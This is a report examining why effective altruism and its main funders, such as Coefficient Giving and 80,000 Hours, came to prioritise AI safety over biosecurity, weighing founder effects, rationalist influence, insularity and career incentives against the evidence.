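# Sociological explanations for effective altruism's turn toward AI over biosecurity

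## Effective altruism, AI risk, biosecurity and the turn to be explained

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of organisations that try to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. It took shape around 2010, when philosophers at Oxford and a few charity analysts in the United States began to compare charities by what a donation achieves. Their early conclusions were mostly about global poverty. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, identified charities that could save a child's life for about $3,000. Health services and government agencies in rich countries will spend over $1 million to save one, according to *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known source of careers advice.

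Comparisons like this one grew into cause prioritisation, a general method for deciding which problems should get resources. Effective altruists usually judge a problem by its importance, its neglectedness (how few resources it already gets) and its tractability (how far extra resources would help). Some of them applied the method to people who do not exist yet and arrived at longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists have mostly tried to reduce existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Global catastrophic risk is a wider term that covers the risk of any worldwide disaster, whether or not humanity could recover.

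The rationalist community is a separate network that shares many members with effective altruism. It formed in the late 2000s around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, whose writers wanted to reason more clearly and worried from early on that advanced AI might destroy humanity.

AI safety is technical and policy work meant to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. *Navigating Transformative AI*, which describes the programme of the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, lists research on making AI systems controllable, work on rules for companies and governments, and efforts to bring more people into the field. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand pandemics, which in this report means mainly engineered ones. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* describes grantees that develop affordable respirators for essential workers, ultraviolet lighting that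 disinfects shared rooms, and sequencing methods that can detect pathogens. Some work on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Concern about such orders dates back to at least 2006, when The Guardian ordered segments of smallpox DNA and received them in the post.

### The money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest funder in effective altruism. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. After August 2026, it published totals for both fields in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

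| Year | AI | Biosecurity | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million | 5.4 |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected for the full year) | over $150 million (part of the year) | not comparable |

In August 2026, the organisation committed $352 million to AI, slightly more than in all of 2025. The AI column probably understates the total, because it covers technical safety, security and field-building but does not mention policy grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a compilation of best guesses about who pays for AI safety, puts the 2025 figure nearer $400 million. That is about 70% of the funding it counts for that year, although some of its entries overlap. Because one organisation provides so much of the money, a change of mind among a few of its staff and donors can look, in the totals, like a change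 across the movement.

The ratio hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, though both budgets roughly doubled, so whatever shifted funding toward AI happened earlier. One estimate puts the whole movement's 2019 spending at about $41 million on biosecurity and about $40 million on AI. This is only roughly comparable with the later figures, because the estimate covers many funders and the table covers one. Still, it suggests that biosecurity lost little money to AI. A great deal of new money arrived, and AI received most of what went to the two fields.

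A smaller funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, leans further the same way. It organises grants for Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $34.33 million of recommended grants, part of it conditional on recipients raising matching money, but does not divide the sum by cause. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorts the grants using the websites of all 89 recipients, and assigns about $29.4 million to AI (86%) and about $2.6 million to biosecurity (7%). One person did the sorting and may have misclassified some grants, but counting every doubtful case as biosecurity raises that field's total to only $2.9 million. The lowest estimate, $2.25 million, equals the sum of two grants, one to SecureDNA, which screens DNA orders, and one to SecureBio, another biosecurity organisation. From a shallower look at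 earlier rounds, the same author has the impression that AI used to be the fund's largest cause but did not receive most of the money.

### The career advice

80,000 Hours, which advises people on which problems to work on, shifted toward AI before funding did. In 2016 it scored ten problems on a scale where each two points stood for a tenfold difference in promise. AI came first and health in developing countries last, with a more than thousandfold difference between them, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. The organisation recommended AI, promoting effective altruism, and research on prioritisation outright, but not pandemics. 80,000 Hours now writes that it has ranked both AI and catastrophic pandemics as "top issues since 2016", which is loosely true, but AI has ranked higher throughout.

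For most of the following decade, this ranking left room for other subjects. But in spring 2025, 80,000 Hours announced in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would focus on helping the world through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can. Its staff thought AGI was plausible by 2030. They would do "little to no investigation" of careers unrelated to AI, and suggested that someone else might start a careers service for biosecurity work that does not overlap with AI. They acknowledged that the fields they were leaving would become more neglected.

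That June, 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025) added the danger that a small group might use AI to seize power, and merged several lists into a single ranking. By January 2026, when Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced the list, the top three were AI systems that seek power, extreme concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. Splitting AI into several problems pushed pandemics down to third place without anyone having to conclude that pandemics mattered less. 80,000 Hours called its focus on AI "a significant bet" and said it could fail if AI progress stalled, the risks turned out smaller, or another problem proved more pressing.

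A third institution, the Long-Term Future Fund, followed in August 2026. It had made more than 820 small grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, it closed because its managers had decided to step back, so the closure was not a judgment on biosecurity. But its replacement has a narrower remit. Lundin (2026), in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, wrote that for now the new fund would support biosecurity only where it meets AI, because the team saw fewer opportunities in biosecurity and had "limited in-house expertise". The second reason is relevant to sociological explanations because a fund that hires people who know AI will be better at finding AI projects, even if equally good biosecurity projects exist.

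### What did not happen

Effective altruists still support biosecurity work. Coefficient Giving's grants to the field grew at least fivefold between 2024 and 2026, close to the growth in its AI grants. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* reports that the funder's biosecurity team was inviting proposals on engineered threats in spring 2026. 80,000 Hours still calls biosecurity one of the world's most pressing problems and an unusually solvable one, and it ranks engineered pandemics above nuclear war, factory farming, global health and climate change.

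The two fields have also become harder to separate. One reason funders give for spending more on biosecurity is that AI may make biological weapons easier to build, so part of the biosecurity budget is in effect a response to AI.

The movement's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, also continues to fund work on poverty. Lundin notes that it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, a one-off increase that brings funding for global health about level with funding for AI, at least for this year. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the organisation spent over $1 billion across all causes in 2025. On the narrower count in the table, about a third of that went to AI and about 6% to biosecurity.

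This report needs to explain why effective altruism ranks AI above biosecurity and why the gap between them is so large. Both fields rank high and are growing, but AI gets more than five times as much money from the main funder and nearly all of the new careers research. The EA Survey, which asks the movement's members to rate causes, provides another measure of the same ordering. That ordering was not inevitable, since Open Philanthropy itself began by ranking biosecurity first.

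### Two questions

Effective altruists first shifted their focus from present suffering to extinction risks, then chose AI over pandemics among those risks. These two changes had different causes, but critics often treat them as one when they ask why effective altruists left malaria for killer robots.

According to 80,000 Hours' own history, its founders began with global poverty, went on to factory farming, and then met researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who persuaded them that future generations matter. They then asked which existential risks were largest and most neglected. They wrote about pandemics in 2014 and settled on AI in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected.

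The argument for the first move is largely arithmetic. Suppose a nuclear war could kill either 99% or 100% of people. Someone who counts only the living will think the second outcome about 1% worse, but someone who also counts future generations will think it vastly worse, because it prevents them from ever existing. At one generation a century for 100 million years, there would be a million of them. If the value of working on a risk is the chance that the work prevents extinction multiplied by what extinction would destroy, counting future generations multiplies the second term by about a million. It does this for both AI and pandemics, so the ratio between the value of AI work and the value of pandemic work stays the same. The argument can therefore raise both causes above malaria nets without changing how they rank against each other.

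Whether an explanation appeals to reasons or to social forces, a cause that favours both risks equally cannot show why one got priority. For example, the Future of Humanity Institute's influence may well explain why the movement took up extinction at all, but its researchers studied engineered pathogens as well as AI, so their influence alone does not explain why the movement put AI first. An explanation has to identify something that pushed the movement towards AI in particular, or away from biology.

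Longtermism could still affect the order indirectly. 80,000 Hours thinks an engineered pandemic could kill over 90% of the population, which would still leave survivors. If they would probably rebuild, while people who lost control to AI would never regain it, then the million applies in full to AI and only in part to pandemics. But this depends on a factual claim about how each disaster would end, which longtermism makes very important but does not establish.

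80,000 Hours is fairly open about which beliefs lead it to rank AI above pandemics. If its staff stopped caring about future generations and animals but still expected transformative AI by 2030, they think AI and pandemics would plausibly both remain top priorities, because both threaten people alive today. If they also dropped their views about AI, their focus on catastrophe and their tolerance for uncertain bets, AI would stand out less and global health might come first. So AI's lead over pandemics seems to rest mostly on beliefs about how soon transformative AI will arrive, how much it will change the world and how likely it is to go wrong.

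People who agree on the first question can therefore disagree on the second. *Best problems to work on?*, a blog post responding to an early version of the 80,000 Hours list, includes reducing existential risk among the world's best problems, then ranks nuclear war first, biotechnology second and AI third. Its author, a self-described transhumanist, was hardly hostile to futuristic concerns. The post allows that AI might come first for a few specialist research groups, because they could address its neglect while everyone worked out how much priority it deserved.

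Sociological explanations account for a group's beliefs by its members, ties, incentives and history, rather than by the evidence for those beliefs. Four have been offered for the choice of AI. The first is that the movement's founders and early members drew on the rationalist community, where AI was already the leading worry, and that their interests persisted. The second is that AI work is more exciting, more prestigious and better paid than preparing for pandemics, so talented people find reasons to prefer it. The third is that the friendships, jobs and money that tie effective altruists to AI companies set the movement's priorities. The fourth is that the community reinforces itself: newcomers defer to people who already put AI first, grants and jobs follow, and those who care more about pandemics drift away or never join. This last mechanism would enlarge any cause's lead, so it can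 help explain the size of the gap, but explaining why AI took the lead requires one of the other three or the evidence itself. Defenders of the priority reply that AI may simply be the greater danger, and that the reasons for thinking so should be judged on their merits, whatever first drew people to them.

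## The claim that founders and the rationalist community favoured AI from the start

For most of the 2010s, people outside effective altruism knew it as a movement that paid for malaria nets. When William MacAskill, one of its founders, published a book on longtermism in 2022, journalists and academics tried to explain what had changed. Some critics think very little changed. They say the people who set up the movement's main organisations between 2007 and 2012 already belonged to circles that worried about advanced AI, and that later members inherited the worry. This would be a founder effect, the lasting influence of a group's first members on what it later believes and does.

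A founder effect can explain why AI outranks biosecurity only if the founders preferred AI to other extinction risks, including pandemics, and their preference spread at least partly for reasons other than its merits. There is strong evidence that the founders took an early interest in extinction. The evidence that they preferred AI is strong for one group of people and weak for another, and critics often do not separate the two.

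### A public movement and its core

*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) gives the claim its most detailed support. Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, spent four years reading the movement's public online discussions without joining in. Gleiberman picked 4,836 texts to analyse from a collection of more than 12,000. They include 849 from the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 242 from LessWrong, and 106 from Felicifia, a defunct utilitarian forum where several founders posted. Others come from more than 233 organisations and from the personal sites of about 90 leaders and influential members. Gleiberman also used web archives to see how organisations had reworded their missions, and traced grants from funders to recipients.

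Gleiberman relied on forum posts rather than interviews. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, coaches members on how to speak to journalists and researchers, so Gleiberman expected them to be franker on their own forums. This is a reasonable choice for a question about origins, because a post from 2007 records what someone thought at the time, whereas an interview in 2021 would depend on their memory. However, forum posts can be jokes or half-formed ideas, and the people who wrote them had no chance to explain them.

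Gleiberman argues that effective altruism has always existed in two versions that share a vocabulary. "Public-facing" EA, a phrase the movement's own organisers use, follows the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that distance does not reduce our duty to help. If all lives count equally, a donor in a rich country should pay for malaria nets abroad before supporting a local animal shelter. "Core" EA, which leaders and committed members discuss among themselves, extends this principle to distance in time, which leads to longtermism. In public, "evidence" means randomised trials, but in the core it can include expected-value estimates based on subjective probabilities. Because the words stay the same, a newcomer can move gradually from malaria nets to AI without noticing the shift.

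The Centre for Effective Altruism pictured this process as a funnel, an idea it took from marketing. People enter as an audience, and some go on to become followers, participants, contributors, core members and eventually leaders. Others leave at each stage. At first the organisers put most of their effort into attracting an audience, with popular books and talks about poverty. By 2018 the Centre was concentrating on turning contributors into core members.

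Gleiberman places poverty at the mouth of the funnel, climate change and pandemics partway down, and AI at the bottom. Rob Bensinger, who handled communications for an AI research institute, made a similar ranking in 2016, placing biosecurity between malaria nets and AI in how strange each seems to newcomers. Gleiberman's ordering suggests that organisers thought newcomers could accept pandemics as a subject fairly easily but would take longer to accept AI. It does not quite show that the core ranked AI above pandemics, because Gleiberman's list of core causes also includes biotechnology.

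Some leaders deliberately left existential risk until people were already involved. In 2011, a leader of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to charity, gave advice on Felicifia under a pseudonym about the organisation that became 80,000 Hours. This person wrote that the organisation should talk publicly about lives saved and let committed members hear about existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, wrote in 2013 that the rest of effective altruism mattered to him only because it eventually brought more people to "the actual plot", by which he meant existential risk. Some members complained of a bait and switch when they noticed the difference between the public message and the leaders' priorities. Another member, who had come for GiveWell's charities and needed several years to accept the arguments about existential risk, "never felt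 duped".

Gleiberman has "no doubt" that everyone working under the movement's name sincerely believes they are doing good. If that is right, the leaders' public caution explains why outsiders were surprised in 2022, but gives no reason to think their private beliefs were badly founded. People also keep quiet about well-founded views that they expect others to find odd.

### What the founders worried about

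Gleiberman's best evidence concerns individuals. The table shows what six of them were doing before effective altruism became well known. The last column gives a judgement about whether the evidence shows more interest in AI than in other extinction risks. Nick Bostrom, who comes up repeatedly, is a philosopher who led Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and did the most to define existential risk.

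| Person | Part in the movement | Early interests | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Co-founded Giving What We Can and the Centre for Effective Altruism | Wrote with Bostrom by 2004; worked at Bostrom's institute in 2007, when he thought of Giving What We Can | No |
| Jason Matheny | Introduced Ord to ways of comparing charities by health gained | Argued in 2006 that reducing existential risk was the cheapest way to save lives through donations | No |
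| Carl Shulman | Influential thinker; oversaw a $5 million fund | Set out an agenda in 2007 that closely resembles today's longtermism | Unclear |
| Rob Wiblin | Ran the Centre for Effective Altruism from 2013 to 2015, then joined 80,000 Hours | Blogged from 2009 about Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work on existential risk and AI | Partly |
| Nick Beckstead | Co-founded the first US chapter of Giving What We Can | Wrote about existential risk from 2010; finished a thesis on the far future in 2013 | No |
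| William MacAskill | Co-founded Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours | Included existential risk among possible causes in posts from 2010 to 2012 | No |

These dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that effective altruists started with malaria nets and learned about extinction risks years later. Ord has written that he thinks Bostrom introduced him to existential risk on the day they met in 2003, four years before Ord thought of Giving What We Can. Beckstead was writing about existential risk while he told the media about his work against poverty. 80,000 Hours' account of how founders moved from poverty to extinction risks may also date the change too late, since Gleiberman cites a 2011 post as evidence that existential risk was part of the organisation's mission from the start.

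The same biographies are much weaker evidence about AI. Gleiberman often treats "AI-safety/x-risk" as one thing, so a founder who feared only engineered viruses would count in favour of the claim. He presents Matheny's 2006 argument as promotion of Bostrom's agenda, but Matheny was also working on biological threats at about that time. *Incentives for Biodefense Countermeasure Development* (2007), which Matheny wrote with three colleagues, is about how to get companies to develop drugs and vaccines against biological attack. If people with his interests had set the movement's priorities, biosecurity might well have come first.

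The wider culture was mixed too. Gleiberman quotes notes from a 2014 conversation in which two members listed subjects that might put newcomers off. The list included AGI, but also bioterrorism, synthetic biology, nanotechnology, cryonics and the suffering of insects.

### Whether transhumanism leads to AI

Several critics trace effective altruism's concern with AI to transhumanists, who hope that people will use technology to escape human limits such as ageing, death and ordinary intelligence. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres (2024) group transhumanism with rationalism, effective altruism, longtermism and three smaller movements, and argue that this family of ideas has roots in eugenics and motivates the attempt to build AGI. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) reports a related criticism from Gebru, Torres and others, who think that AI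 safety's ties to these movements made the field ideologically uniform and shut out people who did not belong.

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute and Luke Kemp at a similar centre in Cambridge. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argue that the study of existential risk began with what they call the techno-utopian approach and is still dominated by it. The approach combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism (the view that we should maximise the total amount of well-being) and strong longtermism (the view that in some situations we should choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future). By May 2021, the two papers in which Bostrom defined existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose a different framework had 24.

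Few people share this combination of views. Cremer and Kemp mention a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp grant that an unrepresentative outlook can be correct, but they object to relying on a single such outlook when so much about ethics and the future is uncertain.

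Transhumanism does not obviously favour AI over pandemics. Transhumanists also cared about biotechnology, because they hoped it would lengthen lives and enhance bodies, and people who follow a technology for its promise may be quick to notice its dangers. Bostrom's definition of existential risk, however, may favour AI. It covers extinction, any permanent failure to reach what he calls technological maturity, and any future in which humanity reaches it in an irredeemably flawed form. An engineered pandemic could kill everyone or cause a collapse from which the survivors never recover. An AI with the wrong goals could do either, and it could also produce an advanced civilisation that contains little of value, which would be a catastrophe under this definition even if people survived. Anyone who starts from the definition therefore has more ways to classify AI as an existential risk. This effect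 comes from philosophy more than from social ties, since it would work on a reader who accepted the definition without having met a transhumanist.

### An institute with one subject

The organisation with the clearest founding preference for AI is older than effective altruism. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in 2000. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, describe it as a transhumanist organisation that set out to prepare for the singularity, the point at which machines overtake human intelligence. Gleiberman cites the institute's material from 2002, five years before GiveWell was founded, as an example of transhumanists arguing that their goals were the best use of charitable donations, measured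 by lives saved or improved per dollar. Some transhumanists were therefore using something close to effective altruism's method to argue for AI before the movement existed.

Yudkowsky was also interested in AI before he feared it. The institute at first hoped to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, and he concluded only later that such an AI would probably be disastrous unless somebody worked out how to give it the right goals. Critics can point out that he was working on AI before he had the argument that now justifies making it a priority. Defenders can answer that he gave up a hope he had built an organisation around, which people seldom do for convenience. Both points seem fair. His early enthusiasm helps explain why he was thinking about AI at all, but not why he came to fear it.

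Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writing, including a long Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping them decide to join the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI act in accordance with human values. Biosecurity seems to have had no comparable popular writer who drew many clever young readers into the field from outside.

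Even so, his readers did not simply adopt his ranking. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, slightly more of them picked an engineered pandemic than unfriendly AI as the disaster most likely to wipe out most of humanity this century. This suggests that the community worried about more than AI, though a reader could consider a pandemic more likely and still think that work on AI would achieve more.

Bostrom did not initially rank AI first either. His 2002 paper on existential risk lists ways that humanity might suddenly become extinct, in very rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, one place above a genetically engineered pathogen.

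The founder claim therefore fits Yudkowsky and his institute well but the Oxford founders poorly. If effective altruists inherited a preference for AI, it probably came less from the founders of their own charities than from people on LessWrong and Felicifia and from Bostrom's later work, especially his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. This explanation is still sociological, but it makes the preference for AI less inevitable. The founders of Giving What We Can could have listened to the same people and stayed with Matheny's interest in biodefence, so something must have persuaded them, or at least those who joined later, to favour AI.

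### How a founding preference could spread

Early members can keep their influence by becoming the recognised experts. Taillandier and colleagues drew on more than 200 interviews to compare effective altruists' work on tropical disease, cultured meat and AI safety. Tropical medicine already had experts and treatments. Effective altruists brought their own definition of neglect, which led some of them to count malaria as neglected, although specialists leave it out of that category. They paid for wider distribution of bed nets and deworming pills, and had little contact with the scientists. In cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, they funded non-profits, joined start-ups and founded a few. Some scientists and entrepreneurs complained to the interviewers that effective altruists knew too little about the field.

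AI safety, by contrast, had hardly any experts. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy, had earlier declined to recommend MIRI. In 2016 he wrote that no mainstream field specialised in the risks of advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. This was a reasonable description of the field at the time, but a funder who reasons this way will rely on the people who first raised the concern to judge how serious it is.

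Taillandier and colleagues did not study biosecurity, but it looks more like tropical medicine in that epidemiologists, public health agencies and defence laboratories were working on it before effective altruists were. A funder could therefore consult experts independent of effective altruism. Transformer similarly notes that effective altruists make up a small part of global health and animal welfare but dominate AI safety, partly because they took it up so early.

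Once a field exists, its institutions can reproduce its priorities. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied what they call the epistemic culture of AI safety, the shared values and habits by which its members come to regard something as known. In an abstract on the website of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, they name four sites where this happens: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

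These factors could work together. For example, a computer science student might join a university group that reads *Superintelligence*, then find a forum where people debate when AGI will arrive. A careers adviser might suggest a job in AI safety. A few years later, the student might be publishing research on the same forum and entering competitions that the movement's funders pay for. At each stage, people who already put AI first would have chosen the reading, framed the forecasting questions or judged the entries. The student could end up working on AI without anyone having argued against biosecurity.

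The study by Ahmed and colleagues covers only AI safety, so it cannot show that biosecurity lacked the same support. For years 80,000 Hours advised people on careers in both fields, and forecasters make predictions about both. The biggest difference is probably that AI safety researchers argue in public on LessWrong, while people who study engineered pathogens keep some ideas private in case an attacker could use them. A subject that people cannot discuss freely online will recruit fewer forum users.

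New members may also defer to people they trust, adopting their views without assessing the reasons themselves. One member quoted by Gleiberman wrote in 2020 that basically "all the smart EA people I trust" seemed to favour longtermism, and admitted to feeling "a vague obligation to join in". The same member also thought the view was well argued, so this was not blind deference. Some deference is sensible because nobody has time to check everything, but people can mistake repetition for independent agreement. If fifty members rank AI first because they trust the same five people, their agreement is little more evidence than the opinions of those five.

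A group can also become more uniform without anyone changing their mind. Gleiberman reports that many of the members who resisted the growing focus on AI and existential risk seem to have drifted away after 2018. Recruitment may have had the same effect. In 2017, Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism argued for explaining the movement's ideas carefully to fewer people, because mass media tended to garble them. Organisers then looked for people already likely to find the core ideas appealing. That probably reduced misunderstanding, but it also brought in fewer people who were likely to object.

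None of this rules out ordinary persuasion. Gregory Lewis, a long-standing member who has worked on biosecurity, wrote in 2018 that the most involved people favour AI because they have "better access to the balance of reason". If he is right, people change their minds as they become more involved because they learn more. Learning, deference and selection would all produce the pattern seen in surveys of the movement, where more engaged members give AI a higher priority. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow individuals over time, including those who leave, and find out what they had read, whom they trusted and when they changed their minds. Gleiberman's forum posts include accounts from people who did change their minds, but those who tell such stories publicly may not be typical.

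### Weak outside criticism

An inherited belief will last longer if few outsiders can challenge it. Transformer, which is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, describes AI safety researchers in the Bay Area who live with, work with and date one another. Many publish first on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, and joining the Alignment Forum requires earning the trust of existing members. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers, shows that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics are linked mostly to others in their own field. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample is very small, and only one person coded it.

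This evidence is more relevant to how well AI safety researchers check one another's results than to how effective altruists choose between causes. The outsiders AI safety researchers most often ignored were AI ethics researchers, who would have pointed them to the harms AI systems already cause rather than to biosecurity. The isolation may also be lessening, since Bo and colleagues write that AI safety has come to include broader perspectives in response to its critics.

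Insularity could still have affected the choice between AI and pandemics less directly. If biosecurity specialists seldom took part in the movement's discussions, its members would have heard the best arguments for prioritising AI from people who had spent years refining them, but the arguments for biosecurity from interested amateurs. That would have biased their choice even if they weighed what they heard fairly. But the presence of Matheny, and of pathogen researchers at Bostrom's institute, suggests that the movement never entirely lacked specialists.

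### Being early and being biased

Some effective altruists reply to Gleiberman that the ambiguity comes from the idea itself, because which actions do the most good depends on one's other beliefs. Someone who thinks that nobody can predictably influence the distant future will give to malaria charities, while someone who thinks that people can, and that extinction is the main threat, will work on AI or pandemics. Both can honestly call themselves effective altruists without anyone having planned to convert one into the other.

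This is a good answer to the suggestion of a hidden agenda. It also fits the conclusion of Taillandier and colleagues that the movement's changes of priority came out of struggles between conflicting moral and economic expectations. One of their interviewees, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, described "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders who had shifted towards existential risk and the rest of the community. This suggests that if the leaders did have a fixed goal for the movement, the rest of the community did not readily follow them.

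The reply weakens the founder claim less, because founders can influence the assumptions people reason from. Ranking AI above biosecurity depends on beliefs about AI and pandemics that do not follow from the principle of doing the most good. Newcomers who adopt those beliefs from the people who recruited them may reason well and still reach the founders' original view.

Defenders also say that favouring AI early does not show bias. The first people to notice a danger usually have an unusual interest in the subject. Volcanologists, for example, worry about volcanoes more than other people do, but that does not mean volcanoes are safe. To show bias, a critic would need some evidence that the founders would have kept AI as their top priority whatever they had learned.

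The evidence for this claim is mixed. Nanotechnology headed Bostrom's list in 2002 and appealed to transhumanists for many of the same reasons as AI, yet it has almost disappeared from effective altruists' priorities. If they had simply kept their founders' priorities, nanotechnology would still be among them. The claim fits MIRI better, because MIRI focused on AI from its founding and it is hard to imagine a discovery that would have led its staff to work on vaccines. Effective altruists who relied on MIRI for their view of AI were relying on people who had no professional reason to compare it with anything else.

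Neglectedness also gave effective altruists a legitimate reason to favour AI in the early years, regardless of any loyalty to Yudkowsky. Around 2010 almost nobody worked on the safety of advanced AI, whereas governments had long employed people to deal with infectious disease. But the same fact also supports the sociological explanation, because a small group can shape a field most easily when nobody else is in it.

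The founder claim is less able to explain the timing of the funding. Cremer and Kemp added up Open Philanthropy's grants through December 2021 and found $196 million for AI, some of it unrelated to existential risk, and $99 million for biosecurity. That ratio is about two to one, compared with more than five to one in 2024. If the founders' preferences had determined the ranking, the gap should have been widest when they and their friends made up most of the movement. Instead, it widened more than a decade after they began, when most members had never posted on Felicifia. An early preference therefore explains why AI ranked near the top better than it explains the size of AI's lead.

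## The claim that AI work is more exciting, prestigious and better paid

In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), the journalist Dylan Matthews reported on an effective altruism conference at Google's campus in Mountain View, California. He admired the movement's work on poverty and factory farming, but the conference left him worried. Several people had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error" beside the danger from AI. Most of the movement's members were white men, many of them in the technology industry, and Matthews suspected that they had begun to favour ideas that suited people like themselves. He wrote that computer science majors had convinced one another that the best way to save the world was to do "computer science research".

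Unlike a founder effect, Matthews's explanation depends on who belongs to the movement, so it could apply to programmers who joined years later and had never heard of the founders. He was comparing AI with poverty, but the argument extends easily to biosecurity. Preventing pandemics takes biologists, engineers and public health officials, and a movement full of programmers might overlook it for the same reason that it might overlook malaria. Matthews (2026) has since written, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, that he was wrong to dismiss the concern about AI, but that doesn't establish why the people he met were drawn to it.

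### Scott Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, whose blog Slate Star Codex was popular with rationalists and effective altruists, thought Matthews had mistaken a fair hearing for a takeover. *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) cites a survey of 813 effective altruists, of whom 77 had given money to MIRI, the main AI risk charity, and 211 to the Against Malaria Foundation. The survey probably exaggerated the interest in AI, because websites about AI risk had publicised it more than others had. Only one of about thirty events on the conference programme was explicitly about AI. Alexander also estimated that the world spent less than $5 million a year on AI risk and about $50 billion on global poverty. Someone who told a donor to give to AI might therefore mean only that it deserved more than a ten-thousandth of the combined total.

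Alexander did not attend the conference, and Matthews remembers that most of his own conversations there were about AI. One of Alexander's readers also objected that "taking over" describes a process. A cause that is still small can be taking over a movement, and Matthews had written that effective altruism was "becoming more and more" about AI.

Alexander also mentioned, but did not discuss, which of ten areas of concern the survey's respondents chose. Global poverty came first, AI risk fifth, and a single option for all other existential risks seventh. So in 2015 AI was well behind poverty but already ahead of pandemics, at least among people who answered a survey that AI websites had promoted. Alexander's figures are a good answer to the charge that AI had crowded out malaria nets, but they don't explain why AI was ahead of the other existential risks.

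Alexander also responded to Matthews's argument that nobody could tell whether a donation to an AI charity would reduce the risk of extinction by a factor with 17 decimal places or one with 65, although the case for donating depended on the difference. In Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), he called the smaller number absurd. By his reckoning, it was lower than the chance that a researcher would win the lottery twice and then, within a single second, be swept up by a tornado, hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists, just as an election between two unlikely candidates ended in a tie. He noted that the argument applied equally well to asteroids, so it supports work on existential risk in general and gives no reason to choose AI over pandemics.

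He also warned Matthews, who cared a great deal about farm animals, that critics could use the same complaint about white men to dismiss concern for chickens. This is a fair warning against dismissing causes because of who supports them. But a programmer has a much more direct professional interest in AI than a white man has in chickens, so the comparison does not fully answer Matthews.

### An insider on AI and biosecurity

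Tyler John, who posts on the EA Forum as tylermjohn, made the most direct statement about the two causes from inside the movement. John posted it as a "quick take" (a short informal post) no later than June 2025, and probably within the preceding year, since it mentions AI models that were then new. John was well placed to observe people's career choices, having described in another comment working as a programme officer at a longtermist organisation and running several hiring rounds.

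John suspected that too many people concerned with global catastrophes had moved into AI and that too few were working on biosecurity. He blamed "bad incentives", because AI was the new technological frontier, experience with it was good for a career, and the work carried higher status. Biosecurity specialists had told him that they had a clear plan and available funding but lacked people who could lead a large project. They would not need a background in biology. John thought AI had a greater shortage of specialised skills, such as machine learning, communications and diplomacy.

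John guessed that the next three to five capable organisers undecided between the fields should choose biosecurity. This is a modest recommendation, because someone can agree with it and still think that most of the movement's people should work on AI. According to an older estimate, 18% of engaged effective altruists were in AI and 4% in biosecurity. These figures alone don't show that the balance is wrong, because the right balance also depends on how much one more person could achieve in each field.

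A commenter suggested two other explanations. The commenter said there were few good ways into work on the worst pandemics, largely because people feared that building up the field would spread dangerous information. The case that pandemics could end humanity was also less persuasive than the case that AI could. John called these fair points and agreed that the extinction argument was stronger for AI. But few people John spoke to cared only about extinction, so John thought that social effects, higher pay and AI being "really cool and interesting" probably mattered more than that argument, or at least had a bigger effect on John's own choices.

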